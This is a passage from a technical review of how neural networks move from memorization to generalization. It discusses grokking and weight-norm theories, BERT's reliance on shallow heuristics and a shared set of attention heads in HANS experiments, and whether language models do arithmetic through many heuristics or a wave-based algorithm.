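In another experiment, researchers froze the weights of a memorizing network and trained only the choice of which ones to delete. The resulting network reached 92% accuracy on unseen pairs. Earlier work had found that the same deletion method can extract good subnetworks from random weights, so the result doesn't show that the memorizing network had been building a general circuit.

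These results do not refute the efficiency theory, which concerns the norm a circuit needs to produce a given output. We can infer little about the norm a particular circuit needs from the network's total initial norm, and a good set of connections may be what makes a circuit efficient.

In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (May 2026), Truong, Truong and colleagues let small transformers memorize addition modulo 97, then manipulated the weight norm as training continued. All three untouched networks generalized, but none of the three with a frozen norm did, nor did the three with weight decay removed. Shrinking all the weights once by 10% made little difference to the delay before generalization, though with three runs they could only rule out changes of about 30% or more.

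In June, an overlapping team reported in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) that a high norm delays generalization without preventing it. They recorded the norm at which ordinary networks generalized, then held other networks at fixed multiples of that value. These networks generalized at every norm tested, but the time they took grew exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling with each extra 10% of the recorded value. The frozen networks in the May experiment had a norm of about 109, while ordinary ones generalized at about 48, so the frozen networks may have needed far more time than they got.

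How fast the norm falls seems to matter more than where it starts. In the 14 runs from *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* that showed a clear delay, the norm at memorization did not predict when the network would generalize, but a faster decline was associated with earlier generalization.

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, separated norm from structure more directly. Howe added a training term that pushed a transformer to represent certain pairs of numbers alike. When the grouped pairs had the same sum, 22 of 30 networks generalized within 50,000 epochs, even though the extra term had doubled or tripled their weight norm. When the pairs had the same difference, which requires the same sines and cosines, 14 of 15 generalized. With random groups, none of 20 did. Howe then imposed the norm history of the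 same-sum networks on 15 networks trained without the extra term, and none generalized. Yet holding the norm low in ordinary training made generalization a median of 8.6 times faster. In these networks, the norm strongly affects how fast generalization happens, but networks with the same norm history may or may not generalize, depending on the features they are learning.

Grokking without weight decay is harder for the theory to explain. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports it on modular addition and subtraction, with a weight norm that rose throughout training. Varma and colleagues acknowledged such cases in 2023 and suggested that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly than weight decay does. That would fit the longer delays seen with weaker decay. This is plausible, but until someone measures the effect of gradient descent alone, the theory makes no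 definite prediction for networks without weight decay.

### When speed decides

In the efficiency theory, learning speed affects the timing of the general circuit's takeover but not which circuit forms. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes a task where it does affect which circuit forms. The task involves in-context learning, in which a model works out a rule from its input without changing its weights. Two-layer transformers read sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the current state sets the probability of each possible next state. A memorizing circuit identifies which training chain produced the sequence and uses the stored probabilities for that chain. A general circuit uses what followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence, which also works for new chains.

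The networks went on to memorize when trained on fewer than about 94 chains and developed the general circuit when trained on more. Near that threshold, networks that differed only in their starting weights could end up with either result, and few fell in between. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a competition in which the circuit that predicts better early on gets more influence over the output, and therefore more of the training signal, leaving little for the other.

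Two experiments tested this. Slowing the learning of the general circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorization by telling the network which chain it was reading raised the threshold tenfold. Slowing the general circuit is the cleaner test because it leaves the network's computations unchanged. Telling the network the chain leaves the memorizing circuit less to compute, so it may make that circuit more efficient as well as faster to learn.

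When training used between 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains, the general circuit formed first and the memorizing circuit later took over, with no change in the data. This is the opposite of grokking. In modular addition, both circuits can fit the training data perfectly, so the penalty on weights can determine which one prevails. Here the memorizing circuit has lower error on the training chains, because recognizing a known chain takes less evidence than estimating its odds from scratch. Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by mean-ablating one connection at a time. Both circuits used the first attention layer to read the preceding state and differed mainly in what the later layers did with it, so even a complete change of strategy can leave some early components in use.

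### Collapse after grokking

A network can also stop generalizing late in training on the original dataset. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained two standard grokking networks for much longer than usual. In a transformer that adds modulo 113, average accuracy on unseen pairs rose to 97% and later fell to 68%, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, trained without weight decay for ten million steps, accuracy fell to about 50%. With a little weight decay, it dropped only slightly. Accuracies of 68% and 50% are far above chance for these tasks, although Prakash and Martin describe the collapse as a return to chance.

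The addition network had not entirely lost its algorithm. Averaged over all pairs, its scores still followed the same three frequencies as at its best and still peaked at the right answer. But those frequencies no longer stood out in the embedding, where the strongest frequency's share had fallen by about 90%. The general circuit may have survived under growing interference from other frequencies. If so, deleting everything except the key frequencies from the output should restore accuracy, but Prakash and Martin did not run that ablation. They did track how much the digit network's output changed when they set 10% of its weights to zero, but this did not predict the collapse. An untargeted ablation like this can therefore miss a major change in how a network generalizes.

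### Does the theory extend to language models?

The efficiency theory starts with a network that has already fitted its training data and keeps revisiting it, but language models usually see most of their training text about once, under mild weight decay. In a single pass, each new passage is effectively a test, and memorizing an earlier passage helps only if something similar appears later. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that test curves in large-scale training tend to follow training curves closely, unlike in grokking. A general circuit in a language model probably forms because it lowers the error on the next passage, much as in the progression regime of Huang and colleagues. Weight decay might still influence which circuits last, but the theory gives no reason to expect a general circuit to replace memorization after a long delay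 in this setting.

The weight norm is also harder to interpret in these models. Most of them contain normalization layers, which rescale the residual stream, so larger weights do not necessarily produce larger scores. In the June experiments, adding such layers changed the relationship between the total norm and the delay.

Language models also have to memorize a great deal, since no general rule gives a particular person's birthplace. Huang and colleagues imitated this by training networks on modular addition mixed with a task that could only be memorized. Accuracy on unseen sums stayed near zero until the networks were about 1,570 times larger than those that could learn addition alone. Huang and colleagues compare this to pretraining, where a model must store facts while it develops general abilities. The comparison is loose because their networks made many passes over a small dataset,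 but the result suggests that having to memorize can hold back a general circuit.

Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and learning speed to matter in realistic settings too, but they do not expect the same sharp transition. Their explanation of grokking requires memorizing circuits that are learned quickly but are inefficient, general circuits that are learned slowly but are efficient, and nothing in between. Language modeling uses many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, which probably vary widely in both learning speed and efficiency.

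## The view that generalization is built on early heuristics

Most grokking experiments train a small network from random weights on a task with one exact rule. A language model has usually learned much of its grammar and vocabulary before it starts a new task, and few language tasks have an exact rule. Bhaskar and colleagues looked in such a model for competing subnetworks like those Merrill and colleagues found in sparse parity. They found instead that the model's later, more general behaviour depended on some of the same attention heads as its early, shallow behaviour. Their study is still the main evidence for the view that generalization is built on early heuristics.

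They worked mostly with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The version they used has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They fine-tuned it separately on two tasks, which means they continued training the pretrained model on labelled examples of each.

### Two tasks and the shortcuts they allow

The first task uses MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models make this decision using three heuristics, each a special case of the one before.

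| The model answers "follows" whenever the second sentence | A pair on which this fails | MNLI pairs that support the rule | MNLI pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor / The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
| is an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced / The actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
| is a complete clause or phrase of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran / The artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

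The 261 exceptions are weaker evidence against the first rule than they seem. In 133 of them, the first sentence contains a negation and the second doesn't, so a model can handle them with another shallow rule about negation.

To detect the heuristics, McCoy and colleagues wrote HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set with 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates. The heuristics give the right answer on half of the templates and the wrong answer on the other half. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It probably knew the relevant grammar, since the same pretrained model does well on tests of subject-verb agreement. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to the training data, BERT performed very well on HANS.

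The second task uses QQP (Quora Question Pairs), where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The matching test is PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling). Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) made many of the PAWS pairs by swapping words in real sentences, as in "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", and had people judge whether the sentences in each pair meant the same thing. BERT scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on PAWS pairs from the same source.

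### Late generalization in BERT

Longer fine-tuning improves these scores. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT for 20 epochs. Accuracy on MNLI and QQP levelled off after about three epochs, but accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until around the tenth. Bhaskar and colleagues saw the same delay in their models and noted its similarity to grokking.

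Unlike a grokking network, however, BERT has not yet fitted all its training data when it starts to generalize, because it is slow to learn the rare training pairs that contradict the heuristics. Tu and colleagues counted 727 such pairs in MNLI (their criteria evidently differed from those behind the figure of 261) and 247 in QQP. The training loss on such pairs took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. When the researchers removed them from the training data, accuracy on HANS fell towards chance, but removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. Ordinary training error can therefore explain why BERT generalizes late, without weight decay or a difference in efficiency between circuits.

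Late generalization is also far from guaranteed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT that all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a later finding that the copies that generalized and the copies that did not lie in separate basins of the loss. Roughly, the error rises along any simple path from one set of weights to the other. This finding compares only finished models, so although the two groups look like rival solutions, a copy that ended up generalizing may still have begun with the heuristics and kept the parts that computed them.

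### Pruning one model many times

Bhaskar and colleagues therefore studied a single model that generalized at least partly. They pruned it with learned masks and mean ablation, using 12 random seeds and removing 50% of the components each time. They focused on the four HANS templates where BERT did best, out of the 15 on which the heuristics fail.

All 12 subnetworks stayed within about three points of the full model on MNLI, but their scores on HANS varied widely. For pairs like "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept", accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. With 70% of the components removed, the subnetworks still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but got almost every HANS case wrong. Accuracy on HANS declined fairly smoothly with more pruning, and no subnetwork with more than 30% of its components removed generalized as well as the full model.

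The correct answer in all four HANS cases is "does not follow", so a model that applied the heuristics consistently would score 0%, and one that guessed at random would score 50%. The best subnetwork did better on the "if" pairs than the full model, which scored 33.0%. The subnetwork may handle "if" better, or pruning may just have made it answer "follows" less often in general.

Nine heads appeared in all 24 subnetworks, including both those that partly generalized and those that did not. If the general and heuristic solutions used separate components, these two groups should have had little in common. Twelve random selections of 30% of BERT's 144 heads would share an average of 144 × 0.3¹², or about 0.00008, heads. Heads that appeared often in the larger subnetworks also tended to appear often in the smaller ones (a rank correlation of 0.82). On QQP, eight heads appeared in every subnetwork.

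This is good evidence against separate sets of heads, but we can learn little from it about the MLPs. The masks could have removed whole MLP layers but never did, so every subnetwork contained all 12. In sparse parity, the competition was between neurons in one layer. A similar competition could occur inside BERT's MLPs, and pruning whole layers would not detect it.

### The same heads before generalization

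Bhaskar and colleagues also pruned checkpoints from earlier in fine-tuning. At the checkpoint just before accuracy on HANS began to rise, the subnetworks already contained the same nine heads. Effective size on out-of-domain data then rose steeply along with accuracy, whereas in sparse parity it fell. On in-domain data it stayed roughly flat, so the extra components seem to have helped mainly with the harder cases. Part of the rise is unsurprising because a very small subnetwork that always answers "follows" can match a model that gets nearly all the hard pairs wrong.

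The nine heads are early only relative to fine-tuning. Five of them are also among the eight heads shared by the QQP subnetworks, although the two models were fine-tuned on different tasks. The simplest explanation is that BERT's pretraining had already produced these heads, which Bhaskar and colleagues suggest but did not test. If this is right, their checkpoints show fine-tuning using existing heads and then adding others, but cannot show how the first heads formed.

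### What the nine heads attend to

Attention weights, which set how much a head draws on each position in the text, are easy to inspect. Four of the nine heads attend to words that occur in both sentences. In the pair about the doctor and the president, they link each of those two words to its copy in the other sentence, even though the words have swapped places. Other heads in the lower layers attend to the previous or next token. Those in the higher layers are harder to interpret, but they often attend to the token that separates the two sentences, perhaps to gather information about the whole input.

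Bhaskar and colleagues think these patterns indicate that the nine heads, which they call the heuristic core, compute shallow features such as word overlap. The ablations are better evidence of the heads' role, because attention weights show where a head gets its information but not what later layers do with it.

### Removing the heads from the trained model

They removed the nine heads from the fully trained model one at a time. L4.H0 means head 0 of layer 4, with both counts starting at 0. The "preposition" pairs are like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager". The "verb" pairs are like "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" and "The lawyer saw the banker".

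| Removed | MNLI (%) | Subject-object swap (%) | Preposition (%) | Clause under "if" (%) | Clause under a verb (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| L2.H3 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.3 | 28.8 | 28.9 |
| L2.H5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| L3.H7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
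| L3.H11 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 70.1 | 31.0 | 32.9 |
| L4.H0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| L8.H2 | 83.7 | 84.5 | 69.5 | 31.6 | 27.5 |
| L8.H11 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| L9.H9 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 74.2 | 36.1 | 32.4 |
| L10.H10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| L2.H5, L3.H7 and L4.H0 together | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

Removing the heads in layers 2 to 4 hurt HANS much more than MNLI. If these heads served only the heuristics, removing them should have hurt MNLI and left HANS unchanged or even improved it. Removing L4.H0 lowered accuracy by 41.3 points on subject-object swaps but only 0.4 points on MNLI. Removing three heads together reduced accuracy on the swaps to 3.6%, while MNLI accuracy was still 80.4%. The same heads stood out in the QQP model, whose accuracy on non-equivalent PAWS pairs fell from 14.8% to 3.3% without L4.H0 and to 9.9% without L2.H5.

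The higher heads behave differently. Removing L10.H10 raised accuracy by 8.1 points on the "if" pairs and 5.3 on the verb pairs, but lowered it by 1.8 points on MNLI. This head looks like part of a heuristic that the model would be slightly better without. The nine heads therefore seem to include early heads that general behaviour depends on and at least one late head that impairs it on some inputs.

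Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that we can't make a model more robust by ablating its heuristic components. Their table supports this for the early heads, but the gains from removing L10.H10 suggest it isn't a general rule. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) offers a clearer exception in language models answering multi-step reasoning questions. Removing a single head that promoted wrong answers could correct mistakes while preserving correct answers. Whether ablation helps probably depends on whether a head computes a feature that other parts of the model use or directly promotes an answer.

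### Is the damage superadditive?

Bhaskar and colleagues describe the joint damage as superadditive and take this as evidence that heads outside the core rely on heads inside it. The single removals can be used to check both claims.

| HANS case | Three separate drops, added up | Joint drop | Accuracy left (%) | Accuracy expected from adding log odds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 75.8 | 83.1 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
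| Preposition | 59.9 | 62.4 | 11.1 | 16.7 |
| Clause under "if" | 21.1 | 12.9 | 20.1 | 14.8 |
| Clause under a verb | 40.9 | 28.7 | 4.7 | 5.1 |

On the swaps, the joint drop is 7.3 percentage points larger than the sum of the separate drops. On the preposition pairs, it is only 2.5 points larger, which could easily be chance with 1,000 examples. On the two cases with embedded clauses, the joint drop is smaller than the sum.

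This is unavoidable for the verb pairs because the full model got only 33.4% of them right, so its accuracy could not fall by 40.9 points, the sum of the separate drops. One way around the floor at 0% is to use log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) for an accuracy p, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. Adding the three separate changes in log odds predicts an accuracy of 5.1% on the verb pairs, close to the actual 4.7%, so the effects of the three removals are roughly additive there. The damage on the swaps and the preposition pairs is still somewhat larger than the sum predicts.

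On the "if" pairs, removing all three heads left an accuracy of 20.1%, whereas adding the separate drops would have left 11.9%. The floor does not explain this difference, because 11.9% is well above zero. Removing L4.H0 alone left 21.2%, so the other two heads mattered very little once it was gone. This would be expected if the heads formed a chain, in which L2.H5 and L3.H7 affected these answers mainly by supplying information to L4.H0, which is in a later layer. These results only hint at a chain, however, because the individual effects of L2.H5 and L3.H7 are under five points each.

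"Superadditive" thus fairly describes the swaps but is doubtful for the other cases. Even superadditive damage would not show that later heads rely on the core, since backups or an accuracy threshold can also produce it. The evidence for dependence comes from the single removals. One head out of 144 accounts for a large loss on all four kinds of pair, while the average head outside the core accounts for almost none.

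The joint removal also lacks a matching control, such as removing many random trios of heads from the same layers. One random set would not be enough. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) first reported a score of 36% for Pythia 1B, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters, after ablating one random set of attention heads, but eight more random sets gave an average of 8%.

### A shared feature or a shared heuristic?

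Removing three heads of the "heuristic core" made the model follow the word-overlap heuristic more closely, which raises a problem for the name. After the removal, the model scored 3.6% on subject-object swaps. It labeled the other 96.4% of these pairs "follows", which is the answer that the heuristic gives.

This makes sense if the early heads match words rather than apply the heuristic. To detect that the doctor has gone from advising to being advised, a model has to connect the two mentions of the doctor and compare their roles. A head that links repeated words would help with this. It would also help measure overlap, but a model can probably estimate overlap in cruder ways, and BERT evidently could still give the heuristic answer without these three heads.

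On this reading, general behaviour is built on a feature that the heuristic also uses, rather than on the heuristic's decision. This is a weaker version of the view that generalization is built on early heuristics. Results for the HANS pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first would help test this reading, but the BERT ablation table omits them. If removing L4.H0 made the model answer "follows" more often on every kind of pair, the head might only be reducing a bias toward that answer, without comparing any words.

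A more direct test would be to remove all nine heads and search for a general subnetwork in what remains. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a suitable search, in which the researchers trained a mask on out-of-domain examples to find the part of the model that generalizes best. If this search found no general subnetwork without the nine heads, the case that generalization depends on them would be much stronger.

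### RoBERTa and GPT-2

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the work on RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was trained on about ten times as much text. It generalized far better, scoring 99.4% on subject-object swaps and 83.1% on the "if" pairs. Effective size again rose with generalization. Eleven heads appeared in all 12 subnetworks and in the subnetworks from before the model generalized.

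Ablating heads did less damage in RoBERTa than in BERT. The largest drop came from removing L6.H11, which reduced accuracy on the preposition pairs from 93.2% to 73.9%. On the verb pairs, removing any one of seven of the 11 heads lowered accuracy by ten points or more. No head in RoBERTa was as important as L4.H0 in BERT, which may mean that a model that generalizes well distributes the computation over more heads or has more backup heads. Removing several heads at once could have distinguished these explanations, but the published RoBERTa table has no joint removals.

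GPT-2 small fits the account less well. It generalized so poorly that Bhaskar and colleagues could use only the "if" pairs, on which it scored 47.4%. Its sparser subnetworks did better on these pairs than its denser ones, averaging 33.9% with 60% of the components removed and 26.9% with 40% removed, the reverse of the trend in BERT. But the sparser subnetworks did worse on pairs where the second sentence does follow. The full model's accuracy on those pairs also slipped late in training.

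They suggest that GPT-2 learned some heuristics for spotting contradictions and others for spotting entailment. The results of removing single heads are consistent with this. Removing L5.H5 raised accuracy on the "if" pairs by 10.2 points and lowered it by 3.7 on pairs with "since", where the clause does follow. Removing L1.H0 lowered accuracy on "if" pairs by 12.9 points and raised it by 3.6 on "since" pairs. For ten of the 12 heads common to all the subnetworks, the two accuracies moved in opposite directions. This would happen if each head made GPT-2 more or less likely to answer "follows", whatever the sentence. Such heads would add to or subtract from a score, and general behaviour would not be built on them in the way the BERT results suggest.

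### Larger models

Bhaskar and colleagues say that their results may not hold for much larger models, such as those with seven billion parameters or more, which could generalize differently. They studied only text classification, did not trace what each component computes, and do not explain why training proceeds the way they observed.

As of late 2026, there appears to be no direct replication on a larger model, and the closest work covers only parts of the question. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports HANS results for Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters, prompted with a few examples rather than fine-tuned. The researchers scaled the activity of attention heads that help the model link a word such as "what" to the place in the sentence where its meaning belongs. Accuracy on HANS rose from 52.3% to 54.9% when they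 multiplied the heads' activity by 1.5, and fell to 51.6% when they multiplied it by 0.8. Heads that handle syntax may therefore contribute a little to HANS accuracy, but the model scores so close to chance that it has hardly any general behaviour to analyse.

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) traced a heuristic that the researchers had planted by making actors' names predict whether a film review was positive. In the language model they studied, MLPs in the early layers were necessary for processing the names, and attention heads in later layers used the result to change the prediction. The heuristic's early stage was therefore in the MLPs, where the pruning of BERT could not distinguish one subnetwork from another.

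*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) traced circuits through ten checkpoints as a language model improved at mathematical tasks. Fine-tuning added some components and connections and removed others, so it did more than extend the existing circuits.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports the closest parallel in pretraining. In seven Pythia models, induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it, appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads, which represent the task shared by the examples in a prompt, appeared around step 16,000, and the paper describes them as evolving from induction heads. The simpler mechanism came first, as the building-on account predicts. But if induction heads turn into function-vector heads, training reuses them and they lose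 at least some of their earlier function. In BERT, by contrast, the building-on account requires the early heads to keep supplying their features.

### What training adds to the core

The building-on account also needs later heads that turn shallow features into something general, and Bhaskar and colleagues say much less about these. They did not identify individual heads outside the core or show that any of them uses the core's output. The main clue about these heads is that the half-sized subnetworks generalized unevenly. One scored 50.2% on the "if" pairs but 19.5% on subject-object swaps, while another scored 18.0% and 41.4%. A third did well on clauses under "if" and badly on clauses under a verb, although the same heuristic fails on both.

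They explain this by saying that each subnetwork kept different "counter-heuristic" components. Subnetworks kept their ability on some of the four cases and lost it on others. If BERT had added a single general mechanism for sentence structure to the core, we might expect a subnetwork to keep or lose its ability on all four more or less together. The later heads could each be correcting one kind of mistake. If so, BERT had added narrower rules to a set of shared features, and its general behaviour was partly a collection of heuristics.

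## The view that heuristics accumulate and are not replaced

BERT's general behaviour looked partly like a collection of narrow rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) argue that pretrained language models do arithmetic in much the same way, using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure for adding or subtracting. On their account, each heuristic responds to a pattern in the numbers by raising the scores of answers that fit it, and the model gradually acquires more heuristics during training. Arithmetic is a demanding test of this view because the model could have learned an exact rule instead.

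### Where the models compute the answer

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models without training them further: GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023), Llama 3 8B (2024) and Llama 3 70B (2024). The prompts were problems like "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and single-token answers. To find the circuits, they used only problems that the model answered correctly.

The researchers found the important components by activation patching, which replaces one component's output with its output on a different problem and measures how far the model's answer shifts. Few attention heads mattered. In Llama3-8B, six heads were enough for addition, and the main ones each copied a number or the operator to the final position. MLPs in the second half of the model then produced the answer. In those layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to solve the problems when the researchers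 mean-ablated the rest.

### Matching a neuron to a heuristic

One neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B is most active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. To decide whether a neuron like this implements that rule, Nikankin and colleagues did the following:

1. They listed every subtraction the rule covers. With numbers from 0 to 300, there are 4,216 of these.
2. They recorded the neuron's activity on every subtraction and multiplied it by how strongly the neuron's output favours the right answer to that problem.
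3. They took the 4,216 subtractions with the highest products. If at least 60% of these were on the first list, the neuron counted as implementing the rule.

Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for instance when the second ends in 8. Their outputs often seem to feed into later neurons rather than favour particular answers, so the researchers matched them to rules by activity alone. Other rules concern remainders, digit patterns, or problems where both numbers are equal. In Llama3-8B, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation matched at least one rule, and a neuron could match several.

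Several rules together can pick out 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, even though no single rule does. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every answer from 150 to 180, another adds a point to every answer ending in 8, and a third adds a point to every answer from 130 to 160. Then 158 gets three points and no other answer gets more than two. Nikankin and colleagues think the real models combine many such weak contributions, which vary in strength.

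The model's mistakes partly fit this view. In a comparison of 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons together gave the right answer a slightly lower score. The model had relevant rules for the problems it got wrong, but their combined effect was too weak.

### Knocking out heuristics in the finished model

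The first knockout experiment removed one heuristic at a time by setting all of that heuristic's neurons to zero. The researchers then tested Llama3-8B on 100 problems that the heuristic covers and 100 that it doesn't. On the covered problems, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%. It didn't fall further partly because other heuristics still contributed to the right answer, and partly because some neurons didn't activate on problems their heuristic should cover.

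The damage was only partly limited to the covered problems. After the knockouts for addition, average accuracy was 56% on covered problems and 86% on the others. The difference was much smaller for multiplication, with 80% on covered problems and 89% on the others.

In the second experiment, the researchers identified the heuristics that cover a given problem and ablated the neurons that best matched them. As a control, they ablated the same number of random neurons from heuristics that don't cover the problem. Accuracy fell much further when they ablated the matched neurons, and results were similar in the other three models. The control is a good one because the random neurons also came from the set that matters for arithmetic.

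Both experiments measure accuracy, however, so they can't show whether the heuristics work independently or in chains. Some neurons respond to a single number and seem to provide input to later neurons, which suggests that at least some of the heuristics work in chains.

### Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to step 143,000

Nikankin and colleagues then examined 13 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, spaced 10,000 steps apart. They first checked when the final heuristic neurons appeared, counting a neuron only if it already matched the same heuristic as in the final checkpoint. The overlap with the final set grew gradually across the checkpoints.

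They next checked whether earlier checkpoints had relied on heuristics that later disappeared. At each checkpoint, they measured how well the arithmetic circuit worked with all its current heuristic neurons, then with only those that were also in the final checkpoint's set. The neurons in the final set supplied an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution to accuracy, and the rest came from heuristics that the model later lost. The final set's share was probably lower at the earliest checkpoints, since the two sets must be nearly identical towards the end of training.

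Finally, they repeated the second knockout experiment at every checkpoint, using 50 correctly answered problems per operation. Ablating 25 matched neurons per layer, or about 450 in total, reduced accuracy to near zero at every checkpoint. Ablating random heuristic neurons reduced accuracy much less.

This is their main reason for concluding that the heuristics did not replace an earlier mechanism. If another mechanism, such as a table of memorized sums, had been producing the answers at step 23,000, the model should have kept answering correctly without the heuristics. The network studied by Nanda and colleagues did keep answering correctly without its key frequencies early in training, but Pythia had no comparable stage at any checkpoint tested.

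### What this method could miss

The analysis starts at step 23,000, 16% of the way through training, because that was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance. A memorizing circuit could have formed and disappeared before then. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the memorization phase ended after 3.5% of training.

Near-zero accuracy after the heuristics are removed also doesn't rule out a second mechanism that contributes part of the right answer's score. If memorization supplied 4 of the right answer's 10 points and the best wrong answer scored 6.5, removing the heuristics would leave the right answer with only 4 points, and the model would fail even though the memorizing circuit still worked. Accuracy after the ablation would stay near zero at every checkpoint, even as memorization faded over training.

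The knockouts at each checkpoint used the heuristics found at that checkpoint. To test whether early heuristics stay in use, one would also need to ablate, at step 143,000, the neurons that mattered at step 23,000. The 79% figure suggests that this would do considerable damage, but it can't show whether the damage would be limited to the problems those heuristics cover, as the accumulation view predicts, or would spread to all arithmetic, as the building-on view predicts.

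Pythia-6.9B is also a poor model for studying a shift to general solutions. It had roughly 300 billion tokens of training data, far fewer than newer models have. At the end of training it solved 30% of the additions, 27% of the multiplications and only 4% of the subtractions. It solved 75% of the divisions, but half of those problems had the answer 0. Because the model had hardly learned to subtract, its checkpoints may show only what happens before a general circuit forms. Llama3-8B solved 97% of the additions and also appeared to use heuristics, which weakens this objection, but Nikankin and colleagues analysed only the fully trained version of that model.

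### Simple statistics in ordinary text

Heuristics also seem to persist outside arithmetic. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 checkpoints of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including some that are not transformers. They tried to predict the probability that each model gave to a word in a sentence from three simple quantities:

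- the word's overall frequency
- its 5-gram probability, which estimates how likely the word is after the four words before it by counting sequences in a large body of text
- how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words

Early in training, these three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in the models' log probabilities, depending on the model. That share then fell and levelled off, but from step 128 at the latest, it stayed at or above 50% in every model. The models' predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then the probabilities of longer and longer sequences. Until the end of training, the models still gave common words more probability than the 5-grams could account for.

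This study involves no ablation. It shows that the models' outputs resemble those of simple heuristics, but not that the models use those heuristics. A model with a general grasp of grammar and meaning would also give common phrases a high probability, because they are common. However, Michaelov and colleagues cite separate work that found circuits for predicting a word from the one before it. These circuits persisted through training, though they seemed to become less effective.

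The share of variance that the heuristics explained also fell most in the largest Pythia models, which by then outperformed the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that these models were using more complex cues. If so, the simple heuristics explain the least variance in the models with the most general ability.

### Are the heuristics parts of an algorithm?

A rule for answers ending in 8 applies to every tenth number, so a neuron could implement it by responding to the peaks of a wave with a period of 10. A neuron that promotes a range of answers could respond to a wave with a longer period. Heuristics that look separate might therefore be parts of one algorithm that uses waves, like the clock algorithm in small networks.

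*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) provides evidence for this in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. These models represent a number as a kind of helix, made up of waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a part that grows steadily with the number. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices of the two numbers to the final position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

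Ablating only the helix from the residual stream hurt performance about as much as ablating the whole stream at that point. Another experiment kept the 4,587 most important neurons in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and mean-ablated the rest. Replacing the inputs of these neurons with a fitted sum of waves preserved roughly 75% of the performance they gave with their real inputs. We would expect this if neurons that look like separate heuristics were all reading from the helix.

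Nikankin and colleagues' matching procedure can't rule this out. It checks which problems activate a neuron, but a neuron that is part of a general algorithm can also activate in a recognizable pattern. In the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues, a wave with frequency 14 peaks about every 8.07 numbers. A neuron following that wave could easily be mistaken for a heuristic about remainders after division by 8.

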